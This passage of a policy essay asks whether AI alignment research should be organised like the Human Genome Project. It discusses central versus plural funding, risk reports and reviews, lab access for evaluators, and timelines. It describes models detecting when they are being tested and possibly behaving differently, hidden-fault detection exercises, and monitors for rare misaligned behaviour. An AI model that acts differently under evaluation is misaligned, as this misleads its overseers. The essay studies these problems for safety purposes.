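| Proposal | Goal | Who would pay | Who would do the work | Would it build frontier AI? |
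|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Study and control very powerful AI early | US government | AI companies under official oversight, with outside researchers | Yes |
| Brundage | Build superhuman AI safely and share it | Countries and companies | One coalition, perhaps at several sites | Yes |
| Coral | Develop AI in the public interest | Governments, led by the United States | Universities, national laboratories and companies | Yes, an open public model |
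| Bottom-up big science | Understand AI well enough to make it safe | Governments, at scientists' request | Many groups sharing equipment | Not necessarily |
| Marblestone and Payne | Map five mammal brains | US Congress | One temporary organisation | No |

### One AI developer or several

Hammond and Brundage both expect a joint project to be safer than unrestrained competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, questions this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less whatever people can. Combining all Western AGI work into one project would give companies less reason to cut corners to beat one another, but China might respond by speeding up. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, but the remaining one would be a more tempting target.

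Forethought worries most about the power a single project would hold, since no rival would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. Brundage would address this by keeping the technology in one place but spreading out control over it, for instance by requiring many parties to approve risky decisions and choosing some decision-makers at random. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold once the project had enormous power. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure.

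These objections hardly apply to a programme that only pays for alignment research. Companies would keep competing, and well-funded outside researchers would be better placed to expose misconduct.

Comparisons to the Manhattan Project make it easy to confuse a programme to build powerful AI with one to make AI safe. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Both concern getting powerful AI first, which is not what alignment researchers want from a mission. A politician who hears "a Manhattan Project for AI safety" may well fund the race for powerful AI and neglect safety. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can launch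 nuclear weapons or a chief executive who can release a model. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a general tool that anyone can use and improve.

### Whether outsiders could check the goal

The genome project could aim for 99.99% accuracy because two laboratories that sequence the same DNA should get the same letters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that alignment research is far from having such a target. It supports its conclusions about misalignment with eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one, and two of those use only the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but phrases like these don't give an outsider a threshold to test.

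*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. The reviewers were writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Still, it suggests that any alignment programme that aims to avoid catastrophes can appear to succeed simply because models are still too weak to cause one.

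Better tests would help, but models can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

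A DNA sequence stays the same when it is read, but a model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it treats nothing in the test as real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because of how often the model's outputs stated that it was being tested.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked, which does not show that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Even if the effect is usually small, a programme could not treat good test scores as proof that it had reached its goal.

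A programme could still set narrower goals. One team could build a hidden fault into a model and another could try to find it, with a deadline and an agreed rate of false alarms. The exercise would show whether a method finds faults that people know how to create, and an independent group could repeat it.

### Disagreement about what the problem is

Biologists disagreed about whether sequencing the genome was worth the money, but they all knew what a sequence was. Alignment researchers disagree about what is likely to go wrong.

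*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) view that building superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction, and that governments should respond aggressively. If MIRI is right, a larger research budget is no substitute for restraining development. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, writing as evhub, 2025).

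In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists. They note that the safety community has mostly seen this year's incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, as a crisis for alignment. If poor security was the larger failure, stronger barriers around AI agents might prevent more harm than a new theory of alignment would.

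People who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about its source. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani, writing as RohanS (2026), is about 90% confident that today's models try to do what their developers and users reasonably intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks the rare exceptions could make the risk of an existential catastrophe greater than 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from models that consistently have large unintended goals, but was not confident.

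This disagreement affects how the research should be organised. If the danger comes from rare failures, researchers need to test models on an enormous scale and build monitors to catch the failures that testing misses. A large engineering programme could do both. If the danger comes from consistently wrong goals, researchers may need a new way to train models, and nobody knows what that is. A central mission would have to commit to one diagnosis or run several programmes under one name. Some parts of the field, such as the work on software proofs that ARIA is funding, have a method that mainly needs to become cheaper, but they cover only a little of the problem.

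### Oversight, sharing and results

A single funder for alignment research would need someone able to overrule it, and few people are suitable. Those who understand frontier models best tend to work at frontier labs or know people who do. METR, for example, has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). A central programme would probably draw its managers, reviewers and grant holders from the same small group. Having several funders would not remove these ties, but a researcher turned down by one could apply to another.

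Researchers already share many methods, and Li and colleagues released their software and data. Evidence about frontier models is much harder to get. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works for METR, wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy useful practices, and outside scientists could judge both the companies and the investigators.

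The question about evidence of outcomes may be the hardest of the five for an alignment programme to answer. If no catastrophe happens, funders won't know whether the research prevented it, the models were too weak or the danger was never great. The genome project could not be repeated without its funding to see what difference the money made, but alignment researchers can train one model with a new safety method and a similar one without it, then compare the two. That would be good evidence of the method's effect if the models behaved as they would outside the comparison.

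### What each kind of work needs

Theorists need time, good colleagues and increasingly AI tools, but few need a large organisation. Because a project's fixed cost is low and nobody knows which assumptions will hold, funders should usually back many theorists with different ideas. Long, flexible grants make sense for the best of them. The case for a large organisation is stronger when theorists want to test their ideas on frontier models, because they then need compute and tight security.

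Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to understand what it is doing. Hammond calls most of this work labour-intensive and suggests that government data centres could serve as a "jobs program" for it. One of his own examples is a reason not to hire too many people too soon. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons, or basic units, in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 (0.3%) received explanations that accounted for at least 80% of what they did, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. The more interesting neurons tended to serve several functions at once.

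A neuron may therefore be the wrong thing to catalogue. The brain cell census began with small groups that tried different ways of classifying cells, and interpretability probably needs a similar stage before anyone funds a complete map of a model. Interpretability researchers could benefit much sooner from central help with getting access to the best models. Brundage notes that researchers outside the companies that have these models mostly study open models, which are somewhat behind.

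Evaluations are better suited to a consortium, because researchers can compare results only if they use similar methods. Li and colleagues had models judge how test-like ordinary conversations seemed. The choice of model used to produce the conversations explained 11% of the variation in those judgments and could change how the judging models ranked. Questions that worked well on one model could be little better than guessing on another. Common standards can correct such problems, but if everyone uses the same test, developers can train their models to pass it. It would be better to agree on formats and definitions before seeing any results, which ENCODE did not do with "function", and to let independent groups write the tests and keep some private.

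AI companies can take part in a shared programme without merging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part.

The strongest case for a large central programme is shared compute and model access. A secure data centre has a high fixed cost, and each of ten small ones might be unable to run a frontier model. The programme could provide compute without controlling the research, since reviewers could award time on the machines as they do with the Hubble telescope. It would need a contract that guarantees a fixed amount of compute, which OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked. It would also need to reserve its machines for safety research. Under Brundage's plan, compute for automated safety research could later go to automated work on making AI more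 capable, which a safety funder should want to prevent.

### A genome stays the same but models change

Findings about an AI model can go out of date within months, whereas researchers sequencing the human genome in 2003 could still use a map from 1994 because human DNA had not changed in any way that mattered. One of the models Li and colleagues studied most closely was Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of Anthropic's February risk report. By the time they published in September, Anthropic had issued another report, in August, that focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

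The best reply to this objection is that methods can outlast the models they were developed on. Much of the genome project's money went into technology, and its sequencing machines could read mouse DNA as well as human DNA. Li and colleagues designed their software to accept new models and new tests, so other researchers can repeat the measurements with little extra work. This only partly answers the objection, because a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. An alignment programme should therefore require researchers to retest their methods on each new generation of models, and should not treat a complete account of one model as its finished product.

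### Open results could also speed up AI

Releasing details of how a company trains and studies its models may help its competitors build more powerful ones, whereas releasing a DNA sequence did not make human genomes more dangerous. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

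This is a reasonable concern, but a company can also use it to hide evidence that is merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. METR limited the damage by keeping the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to take METR's word for evidence they can't check.

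A large programme could go further by making publication the default and letting an independent panel decide the exceptions. The Bermuda rule of releasing everything within a day would be too strict for research that explains how to make models more capable, but it would suit most test results much better. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what each publishes.

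### Frontier labs own the models

Any laboratory could obtain human DNA, so Celera and the public project could both sequence the genome without each other's permission. Outsiders, however, can study a frontier lab's unreleased models only if the lab gives them access.

The labs have begun to do this. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic started giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those for METR's misalignment review that month, which let Anthropic block publication or remove any part, although it removed nothing. But better access for evaluators does not necessarily give everyone else better evidence. In November, METR had seen much more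 but could show readers less of its evidence.

When Anthropic promised this access in September, Gyges objected that METR had too few staff to be a meaningful check on the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary access alone. A government could require access by law, as Hammond proposes for the riskiest models, without taking over AI development. A funder with a lot of compute could also offer it in exchange for access. In the meantime, researchers can do some of the work on open models, but they can't use these to find out whether the newest models have new faults.

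### There may be less than thirteen years

The Human Genome Project took 13 years, the Human Brain Project ran for 10, and the BRAIN Initiative's first plan covered 12. Alignment researchers may have much less time. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were two decades away.

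AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time further. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. By November METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

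The same automation could help alignment researchers. Brundage wants automated safety researchers working on a large scale under human supervision, and if they were good enough, a decade's work might take a year or two. Automation would also change research costs, making large units more attractive if most of the money goes on compute and security, or small grants more attractive if a few people with rented AI models can do what once took a whole centre. Either way, AI development would speed up too, so a safety funder has to ask whether alignment research would speed up more.

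Urgency is a reason for both a mission and separate grants. A mission can put many people to work on the most promising approach at once, which is valuable if there is one. But missions are slow to set up. The genome project, for example, began five years after the first meeting about it. Urgency also leaves less time to change course after choosing the wrong approach, which is a reason to back several from the start.

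If Congress funded the brain-mapping plan in October 2027, alignment researchers could begin their organised search for useful circuits in late 2030 at the earliest. They would then have to turn what they found into a training method. A funder who expects superintelligence by 2030 should spend the $150 million on something else, but one who expects it in the 2040s might reasonably take the risk.
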